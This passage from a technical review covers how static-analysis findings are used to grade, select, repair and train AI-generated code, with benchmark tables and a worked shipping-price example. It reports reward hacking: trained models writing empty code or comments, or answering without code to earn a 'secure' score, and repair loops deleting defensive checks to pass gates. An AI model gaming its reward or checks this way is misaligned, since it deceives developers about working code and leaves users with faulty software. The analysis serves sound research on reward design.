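| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 / 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.31 / 0.40 | 11.2% / 11.2% / 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 / 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 0.24 / 0.30 | 10.7% / 9.2% / 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 / 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.32 / 0.21 / 0.25 | 14.8% / 9.2% / 8.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, code from GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the average human repository, so the twofold difference between agents and people looks much less like a fixed limit of the models. But the prompt names several of the faults that the two scores measure, so neither score is an independent measure of the improvement.

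The instructions made the code start out better but mostly didn't stop it from getting worse. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12%, and GPT 5.5 passed 18 checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt instead of 29. With only 36 problems, some of that drop could be chance, but a grader who looked only at the quality scores would miss it.

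OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since this study, so its pass rates are out of date. The grading problem it raises remains, because a benchmark that requires only one change can't measure how quality develops over several.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks can't show what happens when developers review, edit and reject a model's code. Hao He and colleagues (2025) studied 807 GitHub repositories that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period. If projects that adopt Cursor go from 100 warnings to 130, while similar projects without it go from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 20 warnings, because 10 would probably have appeared anyway.

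Kadam quotes the study's main result, a large but temporary increase in development speed and a "substantial and persistent increase in static analysis warnings and code complexity". This study has the best design of the field studies here for estimating the effect of adopting a tool. The estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. A team that adopts Cursor because it is about to build something big would break that assumption.

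The design also can't identify the source of the extra warnings. As Liu and colleagues point out, signs that a project has adopted a tool don't show which commits AI wrote. Some of the warnings could come from people working faster or reviewing less carefully. This matters for grading the model, though it hardly matters to a team deciding whether to adopt a tool.

### Findings that stay in the code

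Liu and colleagues instead looked for commits that AI assistants had signed, for example with a bot account or a "Co-authored-by" line. They found 302,600 such commits in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran Pylint, ESLint and Semgrep on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one finding. Of the 484,366 findings in total, 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were likely errors and 4.7% were security findings. Claude's commits introduced an average of 1.95 findings and Devin's 0.89, but these averages aren't adjusted for commit size or the kind of work, so they can't be used to rank the tools.

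The AI commits also removed many findings, and for code smells the study reports slightly more removals (439,817) than introductions (432,748). This difference may come from the matching method. If a commit inserts a long block of code, an old finding below it may move too far to match. The study then counts the finding as removed from its old position, but doesn't count it as introduced at its new one because the line itself hasn't changed. Such errors in just 1.6% of the smells would account for the whole difference. For security, the commits introduced about 1.5 times as many findings as they removed, despite this bias in their favor.

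Of the findings that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository. The rate was 21.3% for findings less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. Developers may remove most findings either quickly or not at all, though the older commits also came from other projects and earlier models. Some findings were never fixed but were counted as resolved because someone deleted or rewrote the whole file.

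The survival rate is also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 99 findings by hand. The accuracy figures they report imply that their software had labeled 45 of these as surviving, about twice the rate in the full data. The true survival rate could be anywhere from 16% to 33%, depending on how one corrects for the errors in this sample.

The study has no human comparison group. Developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so Liu and colleagues did not trust any set of commits to be purely human. Their data show that findings from AI commits remain in real projects, but not that they remain longer than findings from human commits.

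### AI code at Google

Byte-level records solve that problem, at least inside one company. Tran and colleagues analyzed changes submitted at Google from April 2025 to April 2026, when AI's share of new code rose from 29% to 69%. They compared findings in 10.46 million lines of C++ that developers had already reviewed and edited.

The differences were small in most categories. Per line, AI code had 1.23 times as many findings about efficiency as human code, 1.08 times as many about maintainability and 0.94 times as many about correctness and safety. Much of the excess came from unnecessary copying of data and from the "Interface and Coupling Burden" category, where the AI rate was 1.15 times the human rate.

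Nearly 99% of the findings in that category came from two checks on header files, although its name suggests problems with the software's architecture. One check detects missing or unused `#include` lines, and the other detects definitions that don't belong in a header. These problems can matter in a large C++ project, but they are easy to correct. In the other four maintainability categories, including unused code and complex control flow, AI code had slightly fewer findings than human code.

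AI changes needed more review than human changes, with 1.39 times as many comments and 1.92 times as many comment threads that reviewers had to resolve before approval. These figures are not adjusted for size, though, and the median AI change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for human changes. AI changes also failed to build more often, but developers reverted them slightly less often after approval.

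Tran and colleagues also tracked the computing resources that functions used in production. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by humans, and memory use grew about 8% more. This is an unusually direct sign that some of the efficiency findings matter, although the functions that developers give to AI may differ in other ways.

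The study identifies AI-generated code with unusual confidence, but it can't show that AI caused the differences, because tasks weren't assigned at random. The results also combine a year's worth of different models, from simple autocompletion to agents, so they are not a grade for any one model.

### Code that developers label as AI-generated

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked for AI-generated code on GitHub by searching for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They compared 36,855 functions and other code units, and 7,471 whole files, with human code from the same repositories. The human code was in the same language, usually of similar length, and written before the repository's first known AI commit.

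Most measures of structure and complexity barely differed between the two groups. AI code had fewer CodeQL alerts (10.0 per thousand lines, compared with 13.6) but the same rate of high-risk alerts. These differences are much smaller than in studies that ask a model for isolated functions, possibly because the comparison controlled for repository and length, and because developers had chosen and edited this code before committing it.

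Clones made up 14% of the lines in AI files and 28% in human files, which is surprising given the growing duplication in SlopCodeBench. Mao and colleagues seem to have searched for clones among the files they collected, not in each full repository. They often chose two human files for every AI file, preferably from the same directory, where files tend to resemble each other. The difference remained when they used only one human file per AI file, but the comparison still doesn't test whether AI code duplicates the code around it.

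Over 90 days, AI code received more follow-up edits than human code and took longer to settle. This comparison may also be unfair, because Mao and colleagues took the human code from periods when a repository's size was stable and describe no such restriction for the AI code. Code from a stable period would probably need fewer edits, whoever wrote it.

Developers who label their AI code may also be unusual, and most of the labels name ChatGPT rather than a coding agent. The study is good evidence that labeled AI code can look much like the human code around it, but weaker evidence about the agents that now write whole features.

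### A direct test

All four field studies measure maintainability through findings, complexity or later edits, and none of them assigned AI help at random. *Echoes of AI*, an experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues, tests maintainability more directly. Developers evolve code that others wrote with or without AI help, and the experiment measures that work, which maintainable code should make easier.

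A company could run a small version of this itself. It would randomly assign developers to build the same feature with or without an agent, then ask other developers to make the next change without telling them whether the original developer used one. It would measure how long the second group takes and whether its code passes hidden tests. Changes to the same person's code are not independent, so the precision of the result depends more on the number of original authors than on the number of changes.

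If the company also counts the introduced findings before the second group starts, it can check whether they predict slower or faulty changes among features of similar length. It could then remove from the grade any rules whose findings predict neither.

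## Using findings to select or revise code

Two methods use findings to improve code without retraining the model. Best-of-n keeps the candidate program with the least serious findings, and an analyzer loop returns the findings to the model for repair. Both reduce the number of findings, and the loop reduces it much more. But in the largest comparison so far, an LLM judge rated the loop's code lower than code from best-of-n at the same budget.

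### Best-of-n with a test filter

The version that Kadam used in his experiments works like this:

1. The model writes n programs from the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The software runs the public tests and discards the programs that fail.
3. It runs the analyzers on the rest and adds up the weights of each program's findings.
4. It keeps the program with the lowest total.

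Hidden tests and independent measures come in only afterward, to grade the winner.

Suppose the shop's model writes Version A, Version B, the two-line stub and a copy of Version A that wrongly sets the German base fee to 40 euros. The last two fail the tests and are removed. Version A then ranks above Version B because it has fewer findings. Without the tests, the copy with the wrong fee would tie with Version A.

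Even a weak signal can be useful for this. If quality and the weighted total are roughly normally distributed, and their correlation within a task has strength r, the expected gain in quality over a random candidate is

`gain = r × m(n) standard deviations`

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. With r = 0.33, four candidates gain 0.34 standard deviations and sixteen gain 0.58, so four times the cost buys less than twice the benefit.

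The filter can remove only those incorrect programs that fail the public tests. With Gemma 4 31B, the share of tasks that Kadam's best-of-n solved from HumanEval+ and a similar older benchmark fell from 93.8% with a single attempt to 90.6% with two candidates and 89.2% with eight. On newer LiveCodeBench problems, the share rose from 69.9% to 71.2% and then 74.8%. Extra candidates raise the chance of finding a correct program, but also of finding a tidy one that passes the public tests and fails the hidden ones.

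### The analyzer loop

Blyth and colleagues tested a loop with GPT-4o on PythonSecurityEval, a set of 470 Python tasks:

1. The model writes a program, and Bandit and Pylint check it.
2. The software selects some of the findings, favoring those with high weights. It inserts each description into the code at the right line, with markers around the faulty passage.
3. The model returns a complete revised program. If the current program fails its tests, the prompt also includes the error details.
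4. The software keeps the revision if its fitness is at least as high as the current program's.
5. The process repeats for up to ten rounds.

The fitness of a program that passes all its tests is the negative sum of its findings' weights. A program that fails any test gets minus infinity. A Bandit finding weighs 30, 20 or 10 depending on its severity, and every Pylint finding weighs 3. The researchers chose the weights by expert consensus and call them preliminary. (The published pseudocode runs only while fitness is above zero, which can never happen, so this is presumably a misprint for "below zero".)

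The loop might revise Version B as follows, using the same five Pylint rules as in the French-delivery example. All the revisions pass the four original tests.

| Round | Revision | Findings left | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | −9 |
| 1 | Create a new `quotes` list in each call | 2 | −6 |
| 2 | Change `except:` to `except Exception:` | 2 | −6 |
| 3 | Set `cost = 0.0` at the top | 1 | −3 |
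| 4 | Delete the exception handler | 0 | 0 |

The first revision fixes a real fault. The second replaces one finding with another, and the loop keeps it because it accepts tied scores. The third ensures that `cost` always has a value, which removes the only finding related to the problem with French parcels. The final program has a perfect score, but it still charges nothing for shipping to France and still repeats the member discount in three formulas.

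Blyth and colleagues tried returning different numbers of findings per round. Each of the first three result columns shows the share of programs with at least one finding of that kind, before and after the loop.

| Findings per round | Bandit | Pylint, convention | Pylint, warning | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% → 15.3% | 85.6% → 32.6% | 59.1% → 21.7% | 36.8% → 47.5% |
| 2 | 45.1% → 13.4% | 85.9% → 18.2% | 56.9% → 12.8% | 36.7% → 46.6% |
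| 3 | 42.7% → 13.8% | 87.0% → 13.6% | 56.2% → 14.0% | 35.7% → 46.6% |
| 5 | 44.6% → 14.9% | 85.8% → 11.4% | 57.1% → 13.1% | 37.2% → 47.5% |
| All | 44.7% → 14.3% | 84.2% → 12.3% | 54.6% → 10.8% | 38.2% → 47.8% |

These are large reductions, although the three figures in the abstract (13%, 11% and 11%) come from three different rows. One finding per round was too few, and many programs stopped improving after three or four rounds. GPT-4o was very good at adding missing documentation and removing unused imports. It was much worse at fixing problems in Pylint's "error" category, and the share of programs with such problems fell only from about 21% to 15%.

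None of these columns is an independent measure, because the loop used the same tools to revise the code. It based revisions on Bandit and Pylint findings, used test results to choose which revisions to keep, and added test error messages to the prompt. The gain of about ten points in correctness may therefore come more from the test feedback than from the analyzers. The loop also used as many as ten extra model calls per program, and the study did not compare it with a simpler method allowed the same number of calls.

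The test gate can also accept a revision that breaks a program's syntax. When the current program and the revision both fail the tests, the loop keeps the one with the lower total weight, and more than half of the programs still failed at the end. If an edit breaks the syntax of a failing program, Pylint can report little except the syntax error, which has a weight of 3, so the loop may well keep the broken version. GPT-4o introduced syntax errors 189 times. The loop probably rejected some of them, but syntax errors were still among the ten most common findings afterward. Ranking programs that don't parse below all others would keep the loop from preferring them.

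### Kadam's comparison at equal budgets

Kadam gave every method the same maximum number of model calls: one, four, eight or sixteen per task. He used Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models, and ran every configuration three times. Besides best-of-n and an analyzer loop, he tested five common techniques:

- a **quality instruction** in the prompt;
- a **plan** of the program's structure before the code;
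- **Self-Refine**, in which the model criticizes and revises its own work;
- a **reviewer**, a second model role that criticizes the code;
- **retrieval** of style-guide passages and secure examples.

He also fine-tuned the Gemma models. The quality instruction, the plan and retrieval need only one call, so the rest of their budget went to best-of-n with the same ranker.

His loop resembles that of Blyth and colleagues. Each round, it returns at most three findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety (which checks dependencies for known vulnerabilities), with security findings first. It keeps a revision only if the public tests pass and the number of findings falls.

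The table shows results for a budget of four calls, averaged over the four models. The averages are calculated from Kadam's figures for each model. The CWEval and BaxBench columns show the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

| Method | Finding density | LLM judge (1 to 5) | CWEval | BaxBench | Human rating, relative to best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (one call) | 26.5 | 3.89 | 54.2% | 37.0% | |
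| Quality instruction | 25.1 | 4.02 | 55.4% | 38.3% | −0.19 |
| Plan | 23.6 | 4.17 | 53.2% | 37.2% | −0.08 |
| Self-Refine | 24.1 | 4.13 | 53.4% | 39.2% | −0.16 |
| Reviewer | 22.7 | 4.25 | 55.0% | 39.5% | −0.04 |
| Retrieval | 20.6 | 4.23 | 55.3% | 42.1% | −0.06 |
| Best-of-4 | 19.3 | 4.35 | 58.0% | 42.9% | 0 |
| Analyzer loop | 10.0 | 4.02 | 60.5% | 41.7% | −0.14 |

Across the models, the loop's code had 61% to 64% fewer maintainability findings per thousand lines than code from a single attempt. Best-of-4's code had only about a quarter fewer. But the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated the loop's code below best-of-4's on all four models, by 0.17 to 0.54 points. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated it lower on three of the four and higher on none. Human ratings were also slightly lower, but the difference was well within the margin of error of 0.26.

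The finding counts come from SonarQube, which in this setup also imported the reports of Pylint, Bandit and Safety, the same tools that guided the loop and the best-of-n ranker. The counts are therefore not fully independent, because some of the reduction is in findings the loop used as feedback. Kadam acknowledges this and bases his main conclusions on measures that don't use those reports.

Some of those results favor the loop. Its code got a judge score at least 0.2 points higher than a single attempt's on three of the four models. Its CWEval results were higher than best-of-4's on every model, although each difference was within the margin of error. The loop also tended to stop early and used only about 60% of its budget, so a comparison that matched actual usage might favor it more. It seems to have improved the code somewhat, but by much less than the drop in findings suggests.

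The other techniques perform worse, and most of their improvement over a single attempt seems to come from the extra calls. With one call, the quality instruction raised the finding density on all four models by 4.0 to 7.1 findings per thousand lines, and the code got 9% to 14% longer.

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B. Only one beat best-of-n on its main measure by more than the margin of error, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. Blyth and colleagues' loop, one of the 66, averaged 4.27 calls per task, against 4.19 for best-of-n. The loop scored 52.8% on CWEval, better than a single attempt (47.9%) but worse than best-of-n (57.1%).

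The loop's Pylint score was 6.13 out of 10, below the 6.83 for a single attempt. This is surprising for a loop driven by Pylint, and hard to reconcile with the main comparison. Pylint's score weights errors five times as heavily as other findings, while the loop weights all findings equally, but this difference alone seems unlikely to explain the result. Kadam's implementation had come close to the original result with GPT-4o (13.5% of programs flagged by Bandit, against 14.3%), so the method may transfer poorly to other models and tasks.

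### Correctness on old and new tasks

Kadam's loop had a public-test gate, but correctness on HumanEval+ still fell a lot. The table shows the share of tasks solved with a single attempt, best-of-4 and the loop, in that order. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long tasks in real repositories. Its developers wrote the tasks from scratch and released them in July 2026.

| Model | HumanEval+ | Contests after July 1, 2026 | DeepSWE |
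|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4 / 98.1 / 90.2 | 69.8 / 68.0 / 72.2 | 75.2 / 71.9 / 66.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3 / 84.9 / 84.9 | 21.9 / 25.3 / 22.7 | 18.0 / 19.7 / 18.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1 / 94.0 / 86.1 | 27.7 / 29.1 / 28.5 | 15.5 / 15.5 / 14.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 89.2 / 86.4 / 84.1 | 23.0 / 24.1 / 22.3 | 10.2 / 10.2 / 9.4 |

On the new contest problems, no difference exceeds the margin of error of about six points. Kadam suggests two explanations for the HumanEval+ losses. The models may have memorized good solutions that the loop then edits, or a model that already solves 96% of the tasks may have little room to do anything but get worse. Under either explanation, a ten-point loss on HumanEval+ is a poor predictor of results on new tasks.

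A smaller loss is still likely. Kadam ran DeepSWE on thirteen models, and the loop solved fewer tasks than best-of-4 on every one, by an average of 3.3 points. Many of these gaps are too small to be meaningful alone, and the thirteen results are not independent because the models all did the same tasks. But if the loop did no harm, one would expect it to solve more tasks than best-of-4 on at least some models.

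A gate that runs only the public tests could still accept revisions that break working programs. If each accepted revision has a 2% chance of breaking something those tests don't cover, about 6% of the programs that worked at the start would be broken after three revisions.

### Why fewer findings didn't bring better ratings

This seems to conflict with Kadam's rating study, where the number of findings correlated at −0.81 with his own ratings. If people give lower ratings to programs with more findings, removing findings should raise the ratings.

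Clearing findings raises developers' ratings of the code only if the findings themselves cause the low ratings. Suppose five programs have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 findings because they are increasingly muddled, and a developer rates them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A revision loop then clears 60% of the findings in each program by adding documentation and renaming variables. The counts drop to 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, but the ratings stay the same because the code is just as muddled.

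Among the revised programs, the correlation is still a perfect −1, and it is −0.71 when the original and revised programs are combined. But a program with a count of 20 had a rating of 4 before the revision and has a rating of 1 after it. A strong correlation can therefore exist even when the loop has no effect on ratings. Programs from the loop were only a small part of the 440 in Kadam's sample, so they could hardly have weakened the overall correlation.

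Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem because the model isn't shown the findings. It picks among programs the model would have written anyway, and in those a low count of findings still tends to go with its usual traits, such as shorter or simpler code. Best-of-4's programs were 2% to 13% shorter than single attempts. The loop can produce programs the model would rarely write unprompted, like the final version of the shipping function, and nobody has checked what a low count means for those.

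Selecting code by its analyzer findings can also make those findings a less reliable measure of quality, though more slowly. If a team generates a thousand candidates and keeps the one with the fewest findings, that candidate may well be an outlier that suits the analyzer unusually well.

The same divergence appears among the 66 published techniques. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of the 29 techniques that target security produced code with fewer warnings from a rule-based detector, but only 6 produced a larger share of code that was both functional and secure.

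### Repairs that reviewers reject and checks that disappear

In 2024, Nalin Wadhwa and colleagues presented CORE, a tool that uses language models to revise code that fails static analysis checks. According to Blyth and colleagues, GPT-3.5 writes several revisions based on an explanation of the failed check, suggested repair steps and the relevant code, and GPT-4 ranks them. Kadam reports that reviewers in CORE's user study rejected 55.11% of the revisions that had passed the static analyzer CodeQL.

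A rejected revision isn't necessarily worse than the original, since a reviewer may also reject a correct repair that changes too much other code. Today's models would probably do better than GPT-3.5. But a team that merged every revision with a clean CodeQL report would have merged a lot of code that its reviewers didn't want.

Reviewers may accept a bad revision because missing code is easy to overlook. Suppose Version A had a check that refused weights of zero or less, and a revision deleted it. The function would be shorter and simpler, the analyzers would report nothing, and all four tests would pass. But a customer who entered −10 kilograms for a parcel to Germany would get a shipping price of −6 euros.

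SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, a 2026 study by Yi Chen and colleagues, found this kind of damage in models that repeatedly refined code. According to Kadam, adding a static-analysis gate raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the rules missed the removal of defensive code. These rates would fit three and five cases out of 24, so the increase may come from very few programs. Still, it is surprising that the gate didn't help. One possible reason is that analyzers often flag the branches and exception handlers that defensive code adds, so deleting that code is an easy way to pass the gate.

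### When to use an analyzer loop

The loop is the right tool when findings must be removed whether or not the code becomes more readable, for example when a company's quality gate blocks every change with a serious SonarQube finding or a customer's contract forbids certain weaknesses. On nine further models, the loop left 8 to 10 maintainability findings per thousand lines, compared with 16 to 19 for best-of-4.

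For better code in general, best-of-n is the safer first choice, and Kadam recommends it as the baseline that any other technique should beat. A team could combine the two by generating four candidates, keeping the best, and then running one or two rounds of revision to fix the findings that must be cleared. That seems sensible but would need its own comparison at equal cost.

The repair loop should include as few rules as possible. A formatter can remove trailing whitespace without a model call, whereas GPT-4o added trailing whitespace 217 times while repairing other problems. Each extra round can also break something. In the study by Blyth and colleagues, about 5% of the proposed revisions had more security flaws than the code they replaced, so it is better to stop once the required findings are gone than to use up the budget.

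Before the first round of revisions, the team should add tests to the gate for any behavior the revisions might remove, such as rejecting negative weights. The final grade still needs hidden tests and an independent measure, such as real exploits, ratings by developers who don't know which version is the revision, or the time developers take to make a requested change.

If the shipping example had included one more test, requiring an error for a parcel to France, every version in the table would have failed it, and the model would have received that failure along with the finding about the exception handler.

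## Using findings as a training reward

An analyzer loop repairs every program separately, which takes extra model calls. Training on findings changes the model itself, so its first attempt should have fewer of them. But training also gives the model many more chances to exploit a weakness in the score, and several models have learned to avoid findings by writing almost no code.

### How reinforcement learning works on code

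Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method in most of the studies below, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of programs for the same task.
2. The grading software gives each program a number, its reward.
3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the program's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model to make programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely.

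`advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation`

Each adjustment is small, and a penalty usually keeps the model from changing too much from its original version. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with the group average.

The shop's model might write the same four programs as in the best-of-n example: Version A, Version B, the copy of Version A that charges 40 euros, and the two-line stub. If the reward is the share of the four tests passed, A and B earn 1.0 and the other two earn 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so A and B each have an advantage of +1 and the other two each have −1. A reward based only on tests therefore reinforces Version B as much as Version A.

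Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies small differences in reward. In a group of two, the better program gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however close their rewards are. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often with strict rewards. If one program in ten earns an all-or-nothing reward, 43% of groups of eight contain no rewarded program.

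### Filtered data, preference pairs and rewards

A team can also use findings to filter the training data, for example by fine-tuning a model only on programs that pass their tests and have no findings. This filter would keep Version A and remove Version B.

AI companies also filter training data by quality, though not always with an analyzer. According to Kadam, Microsoft selected code for training its small model phi-1 with a classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings of the code's educational value. He notes that developers of large training pipelines filter for properties like readability but report only functional benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the filter made the models' code more readable.

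A preference pair is two programs for the same task, and training teaches the model to favor one. For the shop, the pair could be Version A and Version B. *Tuning LLM in secure code generation* (Shaikhelislamov, Varetsa and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs built around common syntax and runtime errors and reports a 20% lower rate of errors, including vulnerabilities.

Preference pairs are less effective when the two programs differ in only a few places. Replacing a bare `except:` changes one line, but ordinary preference training adjusts the probability of the whole program, which weakens the training signal from that line. Kadam reports that the secure-code methods SVEN and SafeCoder therefore train only on the changed regions.

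When static analysis findings are used as a reward, the analyzer grades the code the model is currently writing, including any bad habits the model has picked up during training. *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback* describes RLCF, an early method of this kind that combined a compiler's checks with another language model's judgment of whether the code resembled reference programs.

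### REAL

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents REAL, a training method that rewards code for both its test results and clean analyzer reports. For security, the researchers wrote their own data-flow analysis covering 18 kinds of weakness, after finding CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on their tasks. They accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer flaws. For maintainability, they used MyPy and counted missing type annotations as findings.

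The reward is a weighted sum:

`reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × tests`

REAL averages a quality score and a test score, so the weight α is 0.5. The quality score is 1 if the detector finds no issues and 0 otherwise. The test score is the share of unit tests the code passes. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with PPO. The table shows results for the largest, with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of security tasks (SecCodePLT+ and SafeSQL) and one set of maintainability tasks (APPS+). Each cell gives the percentage of programs that passed all the tests, the percentage that had no findings, and the percentage that did both.

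| Reward | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.9 / 39.0 / 11.0 | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 | 59.0 / 15.8 / 10.8 |
| Tests only | 78.0 / 34.8 / 28.7 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 | 66.7 / 15.0 / 12.1 |
| Quality only | 34.1 / 83.5 / 28.7 | 63.5 / 100 / 63.5 | 56.5 / 94.4 / 54.1 |
| Both (REAL) | 75.6 / 82.9 / 61.6 | 85.9 / 100 / 85.9 | 66.7 / 92.3 / 62.0 |

The most alarming result was on SafeSQL, where the tests-only reward cut the share of programs without findings from 88.2% to 5.9%, probably because pasting values into a query is an easy way to get the right rows. The combined reward prevented this drop and reduced correctness very little.

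In early experiments on another dataset, rewarding only quality led the model to write empty code or comments. That didn't happen to the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, which still solved about as many tasks as before training. The penalty of −1 may have helped, since a test that calls a missing function causes an error. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, came closer to this failure. On APPS+, the share of its programs without findings rose to 99.8%, while the share that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%.

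REAL's quality results come from the same detectors as its reward, so they are not independent. The MyPy results deserve particular caution because Version B, with type annotations added, would pass all four tests and MyPy's default checks. It would receive the full reward of 1.0 even though it would still charge nothing for shipping to France.

Fine-tuning the same model on clean reference solutions, without reinforcement learning, also raised the share of APPS+ programs with no findings, from 15.8% to 86.9%. REAL and fine-tuning differed more in correctness, which reached 66.7% with REAL and 52.6% with fine-tuning.

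Yao and colleagues also tried training with security tests in place of their detector. On SecCodePLT+, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the detector wrote far more programs without findings than the one trained with security tests, as expected, since the same detector graded the programs. But it also passed the functional tests more often (75.6% against 63.4%), and that result doesn't depend on the detector.

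### Rewards for writing nothing

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem when they trained a model to write secure code and refuse malicious requests. Their reward for secure coding tasks was 1 if Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru found no issues of medium severity or higher, and 0 otherwise. The model learned that an answer without code always counts as secure.

Under the revised reward, only secure code earns 1.0. A refusal without code earns 0.8, because the model has to refuse some requests and a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

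The reward of 0.8 for refusing is still high. If the model writes secure code for a request 70% of the time, trying earns only 0.7 on average. On this reward alone, the model should attempt only tasks on which it would succeed more than 80% of the time. PurpCode's training also includes ordinary coding tasks with tests and a reward for answering harmless security questions. These seem to have offset the incentive to refuse, since the finished model refused fewer harmless requests than before.

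In a milder version of the problem, models learn to write shorter code. Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026), in *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models of about a billion parameters or less on short Python tasks. Penalizing only Ruff findings could push the models toward shorter programs with fewer findings, but it didn't reliably make the programs more correct. A reward that combined Ruff with unit tests was steadier and raised pass@1 by up to 13 percentage points. They recommend tracking program length and the types of errors during training, since pass@1 doesn't show changes in either.

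Partial credit can create a different shortcut. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use

`reward = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security`

where Bandit findings lower the security score. The function score is 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. Without these steps, a small model that almost never passes a test would have nothing to learn from.

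A program that only prints "0" earns at least 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4, or 0.76, while a program that passes every test but has a security score of zero earns 0.60. The reward thus ranks a harmless program that doesn't solve the task above a working one with serious findings. That ranking may be defensible, but the reward also gives three quarters of the maximum to a program that does nothing useful.

The pilot study used 20 tasks and couldn't test the security penalty, because Bandit found nothing in any of the programs. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the programs didn't parse. The model's average reward was 0.40, exactly what the security term gives when there are no findings. In *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models* (2026), Sijwali and Saha used 100 tasks and switched from all-or-nothing rewards to partial credit during training.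 The model then passed at least one test on 9% of the tasks, so there is still little evidence of how the penalty affects working code.

Other designs try to penalize trivial programs directly. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) has a "code complexity reward" worth up to 1.0, the same as passing all the tests. A program that fails the tests could still earn 2.1 of the 3.1 available points from this reward and the terms for syntax, format and reasoning. A complexity reward may prevent stubs, but a model could also earn it by making simple code longer.

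### Sums, products and gates

With equal weights, an empty program that passes no tests and has a perfect quality score gets a reward of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.50. A program that passes 60% of its tests and has a quality score of 0.3 gets 0.45. If these two made up a GRPO group, the empty program would get an advantage of +1 and the other −1.

Multiplying the scores reverses the order. The empty program earns 0 × 1 = 0, and the partly working one earns 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

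Weighted sums don't always lead to empty programs in practice. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, give half the weight to quality, 0.3 to tests and 0.2 to correct formatting. They calculate quality as

`quality = 1 / (1 + W)`

where W is the weighted number of findings, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical problem. A program that passes every test but has one medium finding, with a weight of 2.5, earns 0.64. An empty code block would earn 0.70 if the grader accepted its format and the analyzers found nothing in it. Their models nevertheless kept writing real programs. GRPO can reinforce only what a model actually writes, and these models may rarely or never have tried an empty answer during training on 200 problems.

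A product has its own problem, which the shop's four programs illustrate. Suppose quality is 1 / (1 + number of findings) under the same five Pylint rules as before. Version B has three findings and scores 0.25, while the other three programs have none and score 1.0.

| Program | Tests | Quality | Equal-weight sum | Product | Gated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
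| Version B | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Copy of A charging 40 euros | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Two-line stub | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The ordinary sum and the product both rank Version B last, although it passes every test and the two programs just above it fail half of them. In this group, they also produce identical advantages, −1.15 for Version B and −0.23 for each of the broken programs.

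The last column uses a test gate. Each program earns half its test score, and only programs that pass all the tests also earn half their quality score. Version B now has an advantage of +0.30 and the broken programs −0.90, while Version A remains the best. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 studies, also recommends a correctness filter for code generation. One of its examples is Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes its tests.

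With a gate, the quality score doesn't count for programs that fail even one test. A weak model may therefore learn little about quality until it starts solving whole tasks. That seems acceptable, since a team has little use for tidy programs that don't work.

### Static checks in place of tests

Static analysis can also serve as a cheap substitute for running the code. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards, each used alone:

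- **Format**: the answer follows the expected layout.
- **Syntax**: the code parses.
- **Similarity**: the code resembles a reference solution.
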